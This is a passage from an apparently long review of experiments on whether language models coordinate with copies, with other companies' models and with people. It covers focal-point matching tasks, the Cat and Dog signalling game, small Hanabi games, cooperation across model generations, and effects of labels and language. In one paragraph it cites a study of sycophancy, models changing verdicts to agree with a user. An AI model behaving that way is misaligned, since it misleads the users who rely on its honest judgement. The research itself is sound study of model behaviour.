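Aharon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and three co-authors published in 2010. Bardsley's team had put the questions to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. The options in one Nottingham question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The options in such a question paid equally, so players could use only the descriptions to choose between them.

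Players answered under three instructions. Under "pick" they chose any option, under "guess" they predicted a partner's choice, and under "coordinate" both players were paid if they chose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders, and their prompts described the partner as another language model.

Aharon and colleagues' coordination index is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so a score of 1 means agreement no better than chance, and the highest possible score on a question with five options is 5. If *m*<sub>*j*</sub> of *n* players choose option *j*, the agreement rate is the sum of *m*<sub>*j*</sub>(*m*<sub>*j*</sub> − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)] over the options.

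| Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, three Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, three Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, two Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

When asked only to pick, people agreed hardly more often than chance, while the models agreed roughly twice as often as chance. Asking players to coordinate closed much of the gap. In Nottingham, people gained 0.98 points when asked to coordinate, the Llama models 0.29 and the Qwen models 0.15. People agreed mostly because they were trying to match, whereas most of the models' agreement was already present when they were only picking.

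When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families (Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss), the models stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them in Nottingham. Models from a single family agreed more because their answers were less varied. The paper is inconsistent about whether people still beat single families in Nottingham. According to its text, they did when guessing or coordinating, but in its table of scores, the source of the figures above, the Llama models beat people 2.50 to 2.18. It is safer to conclude that people's advantage in Nottingham is clear against a mixture of families but doubtful against a single family.

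Two questions show where the models went wrong. People who had to coordinate on a time of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people coordinated on money and scored 4.33, whereas the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models had scored 2.8 on the same question when merely picking, so the instruction to coordinate did not raise their score.

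The models also used patterns that few people would notice. When offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Most people who had to guess chose 2000. The prime number works as a focal point if all players check for primes, but not with a partner who thinks 2000 stands out as the start of a new millennium.

To compare these tendencies more generally, Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify each option by whether it was the only one with some feature, the only one without it, the central one, or the most extreme. In Nottingham, people's choices drew on nearly all of these properties, while those of GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, clustered on central options. The classification doesn't explain this pattern, and it relies on GPT-5.2's judgement of what makes an option stand out.

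### More reasoning and the culture prompt

Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning brought no clear improvement, and in some cases a decline, which suggests that the models did not fail because they had thought too little about their partner. The longer reasoning often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on a list whose order was random.

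More reasoning can also give a model more candidate answers without necessarily giving it a better way to choose among them. When the prompt asked it to think about Nottingham's culture, GPT-oss-120B at the high reasoning setting often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, and red, the club's colour. Each choice has a sensible justification, but a partner has to think of the same one.

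Changing the prompt helped more. The "culture" prompt told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same place, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or have. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about times of the week and scored 4.74 out of 5. Across all the Nottingham questions, the Llama models' scores rose from 2.50 to 2.66 when coordinating and the Qwen models' scores from 2.14 to 2.31. In Amsterdam, the Qwen models' scores rose from 1.92 to 2.80.

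Saturday night was evidently in the models' priors, and the prompt brought it out. But every copy received the same prompt, which named the same city. By the test of changing one partner's earlier choice, the prompt only moved the selection problem, since it supplied a shared cue that two independent developers would have had to choose separately. The experiment did not pair a player given the Nottingham prompt with one given the ordinary prompt.

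Another prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who had to coordinate mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. With the ordinary prompt, the models tended to choose whichever option came first. With the new prompt they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. The index measures agreement within a group, so people and models scored nearly the same even though a person would rarely have matched a model.

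### Matching people

By a rough estimate, a model would match a person about 30 per cent of the time in the coordination arm, almost the same as the 31 per cent for two people. Ballestero and colleagues did not pair models with people, but they list each group's five most common answers to every question. The estimate comes from multiplying each shared answer's frequency among people by its frequency among models, adding the products for each question and averaging over the 12 questions.

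This estimate is favourable to the models, but the match rate varies widely between questions. A person and a model would match on a flower nearly 79 per cent of the time, because both overwhelmingly say rose. They would match on a disease about 12 per cent of the time, because half of the people said cancer while the models spread their answers over influenza, diabetes, cancer and covid. Ford was people's most common answer for a car manufacturer, at 47 per cent, but 97.8 per cent of the models' answers were Toyota.

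When choosing a month, people trying to coordinate most often answered November (36 per cent), while the models favoured January. The survey took place on 24 November, which probably explains the people's choice, since they could all see the date and expect others to have noticed it. People surveyed in March might have chosen a different month, but the models could not have adjusted because their prompt didn't mention the date.

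Aharon and colleagues tested a mixed group more directly by combining people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and comparing the result with people alone. With the ordinary prompt, adding the model lowered the coordination score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the drops were only 0.09 and 0.49. In an even mixture, about half of all random pairs match a person with a model, so these drops suggest that people and the model often chose different options.

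A bargaining game gave a better result. Two players sit at different positions on a nine-by-nine board with several discs, each worth a number of points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of it. A board with *k* discs has 2<sup>*k*</sup> equilibria, one for each way of dividing the discs without a dispute. Each player would like more discs, but both want to avoid disputes.

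Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of 93 university students from an earlier experiment. The model and its human partner together earned about 61 points across the games, compared with about 51 for two people. A simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player earned between 66 and 76 points with the same human choices. The board supplies an obvious cue that both sides can see, and the larger model seems to have used it. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B, the total was only about 47. More reasoning did not help here either.

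Their last experiment is less relevant to matching, because a lost hiker is not usually trying to match a searcher's guess. The models saw a map of each of 65 real incidents and predicted where the missing hiker had ended up. A prompt about human movement and landmarks reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up at a prominent feature, such as a trail junction, the prompt reduced the average error only from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

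### An informal check

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, tested five reasoning models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The author gave them 75 short prompts, such as "A number between 1 and 10" and "A surprising word", and told each model that it was playing with other AI models. A model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

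A model could earn up to 4 points on each prompt. GPT-5 had the highest average, 1.84, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, 1.64. Overall, the models matched in 322 of 750 possible pairs, or about 43 per cent. That is below the 53 per cent for different models in the larger study, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and some of the forum prompts were deliberately awkward.

All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor town in the United States. Grok 4 answered "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others answered "dog" or "cat". It also named itself when asked for an AI model, which is a poor choice when its partners are made by four other companies.

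The answer 7 is a reason not to generalize from the answer 1 in the larger study. Both groups of models were told to match, but one prompt asked for any positive number and the other gave a range. The limits of a range can change which number stands out, so neither 1 nor 7 is a fixed choice for coordination problems about numbers.

The experiment collected one answer per model per prompt, with no human players and no control task in which models had no reason to match, so its results are better treated as examples than as a measurement.

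### Shared habit or coordination

One commenter objected that the forum experiment showed "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". The models might simply give the most common answer to a prompt, which is often the same across models because they learned from similar text. The author pointed to Claude's written reasoning, where it describes the task as a coordination game and looks for an answer that other models would also choose, but agreed that a version without any information about scoring or matching would be a useful baseline.

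Ballestero and colleagues measured that baseline. Different models matched 37 per cent of the time when the prompt gave no reason to match, and 53 per cent when matching brought a reward. The commenter is therefore right about most of the agreement, but the additional 16 points need another explanation. Copies of one model matched 58 per cent of the time without an incentive and 72 per cent with one.

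This comparison is flawed because the coordination prompt also told models to "Think thoroughly before you answer", which the picking prompt did not, so the prompts differ in more than the reward. Longer thinking alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because the models' answers moved in the direction the reward favoured. The prompt that rewarded different answers also told models to think thoroughly, and copies given that prompt matched only 27 per cent of the time.

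The written reasoning changed far more than the answers. Ballestero and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the reasoning texts by strategy, without telling it which arm each text came from. The share of texts that used strategic reasoning, such as asking what would occur to the other player, was 68 percentage points higher in the coordinating arm than in the picking arm, but self-agreement was only 14 points higher, partly because it was already high. A model that starts with "rose" and then considers what its partner will say usually ends with "rose" too.

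Two players who both say "rose" out of habit earn the same payoff as two who reason their way to it. The difference matters when the partner or the situation changes, because a habit is useful only with partners who share it, while a player who reasons well about a partner could adjust. The evidence here is for adjustment to matching games in general, not to a particular partner.

### Shared labels and free mistakes

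These matching tasks are easier for the players in two ways. Both sides see the same question in the same words and answer with words whose meaning they share, so "Paris" is the same city to both models. Ballestero and colleagues even used GPT-5 to merge plurals, abbreviations and alternative names before counting matches, which is reasonable for a study of choices but removes one way two independent programs could fail to understand each other. The options also had ordinary names that appeared often in the models' training text, unlike a light that could mean either cat or dog.

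Second, the plain matching tasks don't penalise wrong guesses. A player who fails to match gets zero, the same as for not answering. The bargaining game penalises disagreement, but only by a fifth of a disc's value, and the positions on the board give both players a good clue.

The Cat and Dog game sets a much higher standard, because a correctly read signal wins 10, a misread one loses 10, and revealing the animal guarantees 5. If two players read the signal the same way 72 per cent of the time, the average for copies in the coordination arm, signalling would be worth 20 × 0.72 − 10 = 4.4. At 53 per cent, the average for different models, it would be worth only 0.6. These rates come from open questions with many possible answers, so they can't be used to predict how often models would agree on what a light means. But a rate well above the human average can still be too low to justify the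 risk. Hayler and colleagues tested models on this game directly, changing the names of Alice's signals but not the payoffs.

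## Different models, different conventions

Hayler and colleagues had models from several companies play Cat and Dog in its original wording. Most pairs of different models would have done better if Alice had always removed the wall for a safe 5 points instead of risking 10 on the light.

### Cat and Dog between companies

Each model received the rules, its role and whatever that role could see, and had to reply with one action. The prompt also explained cross-play and told the model to aim for a high cross-play score, so no model had reason to assume a partner who had practised with it. In the first run, each pairing of models played ten games, and the scores came out well below 5. A later run paired four models for five games each, with these average scores:

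| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. With so few games, the averages and their standard errors are enough to work out how the individual games ended. In the 60 games between different models, Alice removed the wall 45 times and used the light 15 times. Bob read the light correctly in 5 of those 15 games. With no shared code, he would be expected to read it correctly about half the time. Fifteen signals are too few to show that the models' readings systematically clash, but they are no evidence of a shared default either.

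Individual cells are unreliable, because one misread light changes a five-game average by 4 points, which is enough to make a good pair look bad. The row for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative. It scored exactly 5 in all twenty of its games as Alice, which means it removed the wall every time.

In one episode, a signal failed because Gemini 3 Pro (an earlier version) and GPT-5.2 assumed different conventions. Gemini, playing Alice, conceded in its written reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that signalling was therefore risky. It then argued that turning on the light is an action and goes with the first option, the cat, while doing nothing goes with the dog. It weighed the safe 5 against a possible 10 and chose to signal. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light for an active warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and guessed dog. It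 did not consider bailing out.

Both arguments rest on habits recorded in human writing: people pair first things with first things, and they use lights as alarms. The models learned from overlapping text, and each had a good reason for its reading, but the two reasons supported opposite readings. Gemini also reasoned that another AI or a rational player would probably aim for the 10. That is a fair guess about what the partner wants, but it doesn't show which code the partner will use to get it.

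### When the partner is a copy

Two users of the same product would still do well if their model always interpreted the light the same way. Hayler and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each play 100 games against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, both worse than a pair that always removes the wall.

The models' choices can again be worked out from the average scores and the share of failed games. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in 74 games and signalled in 26. Its copy read 17 of those signals correctly and 9 wrongly, so a signal earned about 3 points on average, 2 fewer than removing the wall. Grok 4.1 Fast signalled in 97 games, and its copy read 44 of the signals correctly and 53 wrongly, about the same as guessing.

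To find out why, the researchers put each model in the same situation 100 times and counted its choices. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral 14B turned on the light whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal they had seen. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking guessed cat when the light was on and dog when it was off, a usable code that it did not follow as Alice.

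A signalling code works only if it gives each animal a different signal, but a model playing Alice sees only one animal per run. If it sees a dog, it can reason that turning the light on is a natural warning. If it sees a cat in a separate run, it can reason that "on" naturally goes with the animal that the rules mention first. Each argument is sensible, but together they assign the same signal to both animals. This would explain how a model can call a convention natural every time and still not have one, although the experiment records only the choices and the written reasons, so it cannot show what caused them.

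The researchers then added to the prompt that the model was playing "with an identical instance of yourself". This was true, and a model that interpreted the light consistently could have used it to earn the full 10 points. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and in the rest turned the light on regardless of the animal. If its copy always guessed, such a pair would average about 0.25 points, since the uninformative signals would earn nothing on average.

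Two smaller models that had played cautiously, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also changed. When they saw a dog, they removed the wall in around 50 per cent of cases, down from over 95 per cent. As Bob, they guessed more often where they had previously bailed out. Telling the models about the copy made them more confident in a shared reading but did not make that reading more consistent. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception in the first run of games, because it always used "on" for cat and so coordinated with itself.

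### Programs that contain both roles

The result changes when a model has to write down the whole code in advance. Hayler and colleagues asked models to produce a short program specifying what Alice and Bob each do. They measured how well each program did when its two halves were paired with each other, with those of another program by the same model, and with those of programs by the other four models.

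| Author of the program | With its own other half | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

A model that writes both roles at once assigns different signals to the two animals, so nearly every program works with itself. The five models differ in whether they assign the signals the same way each time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 almost always did, whereas two programs by Claude Opus 4.5 usually used incompatible assignments. The intermediate figures are uncertain, since each comes from only three pairs of programs.

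GPT-5.2's programs almost always agreed with one another, but they had the worst score with other models' programs. Some programs treated "on" as the first option and paired it with the cat, while others treated off and on as the digits 0 and 1, which pairs "off" with the cat. Agreement in this game therefore depended on which model each user had chosen. Two users who both pick GPT-5.2 can expect about 9.5 points, but if one of them switches to another company's model, the pair can expect to lose points.

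A similar game gave the opposite result. In an adapted version of the toy game Tiny Hanabi, two players each hold a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player plays A, B or C, and the second player sees that move and responds. If both play B, they earn 8 for certain. The first player can instead use A or C to reveal their card, which earns 10 if the second player understands and can earn 0 otherwise. A could mean 1 and C 2, or the reverse, and both codes work equally well.

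Programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 in this game, and only 3 per cent of their games failed. The models that signalled matched A with 1 and C with 2. Letters and numbers each have one familiar order, which these models followed, whereas "on" and "off" have at least two plausible orders. Here a shared prior solved a selection problem between competitors' models that the payoffs could not solve.

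Models that chose one action at a time did not have the same success. Playing Tiny Hanabi with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.88, slightly less than the guaranteed 8, and about one game in five scored zero. A default that works for programs written in advance may therefore be unreliable when each player reasons afresh from its own side of the game.

### More reasoning and stronger models

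The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models, or models that reason longer, are more likely to notice that the light has no agreed meaning. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points in Cat and Dog at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at the same settings, but the standard errors of almost 1 point are too large to establish a trend. According to Hayler and colleagues, longer reasoning made these smaller models more likely to invent a convention and then assume that their partner shared it.

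With three newer and larger models, more effort made Alice more cautious. The table gives the share of cases where she removed the wall. She used the light in the rest and never bailed out.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Within a model family, the stronger model does not do better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which did so in about three quarters of cases. Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion parameters, nearly always removed the wall, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with around a trillion, always turned on the light.

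These figures measure Alice's caution, not the pair's score. A model that signals in 94 per cent of cases could still do very well with a partner that shares its code. But no result from these games suggests that models from different companies share a code, so a high rate of signalling is a warning sign when the partner may come from another company.

In this game, a model can use reasoning to find a better argument for one reading of the light, and also to notice that an equally good argument exists for the other. Alice removes the wall only if she notices this. Stronger models are better at both, which may be why coordination does not reliably improve with capability. But OLMo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-14B chose much worse actions when they had to answer without reasoning.

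General ability seems to matter more in larger games. Hayler and colleagues cite a study of full Hanabi in which different language models playing together scored higher when the models were stronger. The best agents averaged around 15 out of 25, though a program made deductions for them, and the study did not score a game as zero when the players lost all their lives. Experienced people score above 20. Hanabi also requires memory and planning, so a better score need not mean that the players share more conventions.

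Several weaknesses could produce the failures in Cat and Dog. A model may reason poorly about how its partner will interpret the light, or it may not notice that nobody has established a meaning for it. The researchers say their experiments cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The models were also strongly averse to giving up the 5 points needed to remove the wall. In the episode with GPT-5.2, Gemini's reasoning included the point that the code was arbitrary, so at least that failure came later, when the model weighed the risk. One trace is not enough to establish how common this is.

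### A Hanabi rule that only one player assumed

Cat and Dog has no standard rule for what a light means, so it may be a poor test of the claim that models learn human conventions. Hanabi players have many such rules and have written about them at length. One is the "Good Touch Principle", which says that a player should only hint at cards that will be useful to play later. A partner who trusts this rule can assume that every hinted card will eventually be playable.

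Hayler and colleagues used a small version of the game with three colours, three ranks, a top score of 9 and three hint tokens. Players have a single life, so one wrong play ends the game with a score of 0. Models scored well below the 7.7 points that a program trained specifically for this version achieves.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro saw that GPT-5.2 held a red 1, which it could safely play, and a yellow 1, which was useless because another yellow 1 was already on the table. Gemini had hinted at the yellow card earlier. It now gave the hint "1", which pointed to both cards, and expected GPT-5.2 to play the newly indicated one. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a partner would not give this hint about a useless card, so both cards must be playable. It played the card that had received a hint first, the yellow 1, and the pair lost its only life.

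The player who gave that hint was not following the Good Touch Principle, but the player who relied on it assumed the principle. Either habit could have worked if both players had shared it. GPT-5.2 also assumed that the older of two hinted cards should go first, another convention that nobody had established. Mismatched assumptions like these caused most of the failures in the small Hanabi games.

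Gemini may have known the rule, because a model can learn a convention from human text and still not apply it in a particular position. Whether Gemini didn't know the rule or just didn't apply it hardly matters to its partner, who needs both players to follow the rule in the same game. A large body of writing about Hanabi did not ensure that.

### Differences between providers and generations

In a much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and players saw all earlier rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials per combination. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination.

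In ten games where each player gains by letting the others bear the cost, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the six games that the study classes as coordination games, the players' choices matched in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds, with little difference between developers. Affonso concludes that frontier models share strategic competence, but that their willingness to cooperate depends on who trained them.

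Comparing the two extremes, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, somewhat overstates the gap because they faced different opponents. Comparisons within one half of the study are more reliable, and they still show large changes from one generation to the next.

| Product line | Earliest model | Next model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
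| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

Cooperation fell across OpenAI's models over the same period in which it rose across Google's, but both trends reversed among the frontier models. GPT-5.3 cooperated in 23.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 48.4 per cent, while the rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four frontier models stayed between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. The frontier results rest on 56 to 90 trials per model, but the changes at OpenAI and Google are larger than the margins of error.

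In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, standard theory predicts defection throughout, so models that cooperate at different rates are not choosing between equally good equilibria. The differences still matter here because they make a partner harder to predict. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of cases in the ninth round and in none in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of cases in the last round. An agent that had learned to expect one model's final-round behaviour would misjudge the other's.

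The narrow range of coordination rates is weaker evidence for shared defaults than it looks. Players could see earlier rounds, so they could have reached agreement by copying or adjusting rather than by starting from the same answer. The score also counts any match, whichever action the players choose. If copies of one model always hunted stag together and copies of another always hunted hare, both models would have perfect coordination rates, but in a first round between them the stag hunter would catch nothing. The six games also include matching pennies, in which one of the two players wins by avoiding a match.

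The two versions of Battle of the Sexes could in principle have told such rules apart. In this game, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the standard version, both choosing A gives 10 to the first player and 7 to the second, both choosing B gives 7 and 10, and a mismatch gives nothing. The transposed version swaps the payoffs, so the first player prefers B. An agent that always favours the first player would switch from A to B, while an agent that favours A for its name or position would choose A in both versions. Paired with each other, these agents would coordinate only in the standard version.

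Affonso included the transposed version to control for models favouring a label, and also randomised the options' letters and order. The paper reports only pooled coordination results, with none for the transposed game alone. Its averages therefore control for label effects but don't show which rule any model followed, or whether two models followed the same one.

Version changes also affected play in Cat and Dog. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to signal cat, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all twenty of its games as Alice. GPT-5.6 Sol moved the other way, towards signalling. If two companies' agents work well together, an upgrade to one could change how the pair behaves, even if the prompts and payoffs stay the same.

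### Pretraining or later tuning

Models should have similar defaults if those come mainly from pretraining, because their training text overlaps, but each company's models could have their own if tuning decides them. Affonso favours the view that shared pretraining text explains the models' similar strategic competence and each developer's tuning explains their differences in cooperation. But all 25 models had gone through both stages, and Affonso acknowledges that such data cannot identify the cause.

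Studies of other behaviours have compared the training stages and reached different conclusions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decisions. It separated the effects of pretraining, the tuning data and random variation in training, gave each model a profile of bias scores, and compared the profiles. It found that pretraining was the main cause and that random variation had a small effect.

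*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse for a model's tendency to change its verdict when a user states an opposing opinion. The study followed 29 models from the end of pretraining to release. It scored how closely the questions on which a model changed its verdict matched those for its released version, which by definition scores 1. Before tuning, the typical score was 0.03 and the highest was 0.31. Tuning therefore determined which questions led a model to change its verdict, while the overall tendency to do so rose in some models and fell in others.

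The findings need not conflict. Pretraining may give a model a general tendency, and tuning may decide where it shows. Coordination depends on the details, because two models that are both inclined to signal still have to use the same code. If so, the sycophancy result is the more worrying one for shared defaults, although yielding to a user's opinion is very different from deciding what a light means.

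Tuning also seems to affect how models reason about other minds. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), tuned models did better than untuned ones on false-belief tests, in which a model must say what a person with outdated information will think. Models with additional training in reasoning also improved, but the study suggests that they became less robust at understanding others more generally. That would fit the uneven effect of reasoning in Cat and Dog, though it is not evidence about coordination.

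Some defaults, such as the answers 7 and Toyota in the matching tasks, evidently survive tuning by different companies. This agreement does not prove that pretraining is responsible, since the companies may also tune their models on similar material. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would tune one pretrained model in two different ways and pair the two versions in a game such as Cat and Dog.

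## Labels, option order and language

The players in Cat and Dog all read the same English description, so even pairs that misread each other's signals used the same names for the options. Independently built agents may read different descriptions, since one company's software might number the options, list them in a different order or present them in another language. These changes don't affect the payoffs, but each can change what a model chooses.

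### Breaking a tie with a label

In a matching game with *n* equally good options, players who ignore the labels match with probability 1/*n*, so any rule that does better must use a name, a number or a position. A rule such as "take the first in the alphabet" can pick a different option when the names change. Two players who see different labels for the same options can therefore both follow the rule correctly and choose different options.

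How often two players match depends on whether they see the same labels. Let *q* be the probability that they match when they do. If someone shuffles one player's labels at random, the label that player picks is equally likely to belong to any of the *n* options, so the pair matches with probability 1/*n*. If the players share labels with probability *s* and otherwise see shuffled ones, they match with probability *sq* + (1 − *s*)/*n*. With two options, *q* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.8, this probability is 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86. When *s* is 0, it is 0.5, even if both players run the same model.

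Real differences in wording rarely reorder options at random. Translating a list can consistently reverse its alphabetical order, and a pair that relies on that order will then do worse than chance.

### Red and blue lights, and the game in German

Hayler and colleagues tested whether wording alone changes how models play Cat and Dog. In one version, Alice chose between a red and a blue light instead of on and off. In another, the whole description was in German, as might happen when two agents visit the same website in different languages. They kept the payoffs the same and again recorded each model's choice 100 times in the same situation.

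The models did not all change in the same way:

- The GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were red and blue, which was an improvement.
- Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had played almost perfectly in the original wording, removed the wall less often. Qwen3-14B increasingly bailed out as Alice, and did so even more in German.
- Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and GPT-5 Mini kept to strategies that could not work, such as sending the same signal for both animals.

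A player who understood that neither signal had an agreed meaning would remove the wall whatever the signals were called. The change in Qwen3-14B is especially informative because the model had hardly been signalling, so it cannot have switched from one code to another. The new wording made it choose bailing out, which earns 1 point, over removing the wall, which is also safe and earns 5.

The GPT models may have improved because red and blue are more alike than on and off. Turning a light on is an action and can look like an alarm, while leaving it off is doing nothing, so a model has more reason to treat one reading of on and off as natural. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the new names still leave some tempting codes. Alphabetical order pairs blue with the cat, while a player who thinks of the lights as "red and blue" may pair red with the cat.

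These tests measured each player's choices separately, so they do not show how an Alice who reads English would score with a Bob who reads German. A simple rule illustrates what could go wrong.

### Alphabetical pairing in two languages

Suppose Alice's signals are the numbers 1 and 2, and both players sort the animals alphabetically and match them to the numbers in order. In English, "cat" comes before "dog", so 1 means cat, but in German, "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat), so 1 means dog.

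| Alice sees | Alice, reading English, sends | Bob, reading German, guesses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | Hund (dog) | −10 |
| Dog | 2 | Katze (cat) | −10 |

The players follow the same rule but misunderstand each other every time, whereas players who chose codes at random would succeed half the time. If Alice thinks her partner reads the other language with probability *d*, signalling has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 10 − 20*d*. Removing the wall yields 5, so she should signal only if *d* is at most 0.25. Many languages would cause the same problem. The cat comes first alphabetically in English, French (*chat*, *chien*) and Spanish (*gato*, *perro*), but the dog comes first in German, Dutch (*hond*, *kat*) and Italian (*cane*, *gatto*).

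The example uses numbers because both languages share them. If the signals are words, translating them too can cancel the reversal. "Off" comes before "on" alphabetically, so strict sorting in English pairs "off" with "cat" and "on" with "dog". If a German description uses *an* for "on" and *aus* for "off", sorting pairs *an* with *Hund* and *aus* with *Katze*, so "on" still means dog and the players understand each other. But German also uses *ein* for "on", and *aus* comes before *ein*. With that word, sorting pairs *aus* with *Hund*, and every signal fails again. A translator could therefore decide the outcome unknowingly by choosing between two ordinary German words.

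The programs that models wrote for Cat and Dog ran into a similar conflict without any translation, because some put "on" before "off" and others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1. Hayler and colleagues describe the first ordering as alphabetical, but strict alphabetical order puts "off" first, which matches the numerical order. People customarily put "on" before "off", and the prompt also listed turning on the light before doing nothing. "Put them in order" can therefore mean at least three different rules for the same two words.

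### List order

A list puts its options in an order even if nobody intends the order to mean anything. Hayler and colleagues wrote a ten-round version of the Cat and Dog game in which a blue or a red lever replaces the animal, and Alice signals with a square or a circle. Always revealing the correct lever earns 50 points, and a pair with a shared code can earn 100.

Three models used the labels differently in the reasoning behind their programs. Grok 4.1 Fast paired square with blue because the prompt listed blue before red and square before circle. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the names alphabetically and paired circle with blue. It did this because alphabetical order does not depend on how a prompt presents the options, which is a good reason to prefer it if partners may see different lists. DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice reveal the lever in the first round and then use square for "same as last time" and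 circle for "changed".

Grok's and Gemini's programs used fixed codes, so if Alice followed one and Bob the other, they would lose 10 points in every round and 100 over the game. Programs averaged 96.3 points when the same program played both roles. When different models had written the programs for the two roles, the average was 25.5, about half of what a pair would get by always revealing the lever.

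In a harder version, Alice presses one of two buttons and the game turns it into a signal that she does not see. The link between buttons and signals is random but fixed for all ten rounds. Bob cannot work out in advance what a signal means from any ordering of names, so the players have to learn from the results of earlier rounds. Programs by different models averaged 51.2 points, about twice their score in the easier version. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the readable labels had led the programs to use codes that their partners did not share.

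The position of options can also help players coordinate. In another game, two players choose from eleven numbered rows and columns, and several combinations pay the full point. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the first option because picking the smallest is a common rule, while DeepSeek V3.2 chose the middle of a diagonal line of good cells. Programs written by different models still averaged 0.93 out of 1, mainly because four of the five models nearly always matched one another. All the models saw the same numbered table. In the matching experiments of Aharon and colleagues, the list was randomly ordered, so a model's habit of choosing the first item did not help its partner predict the choice.

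### Where labels help and where they hurt

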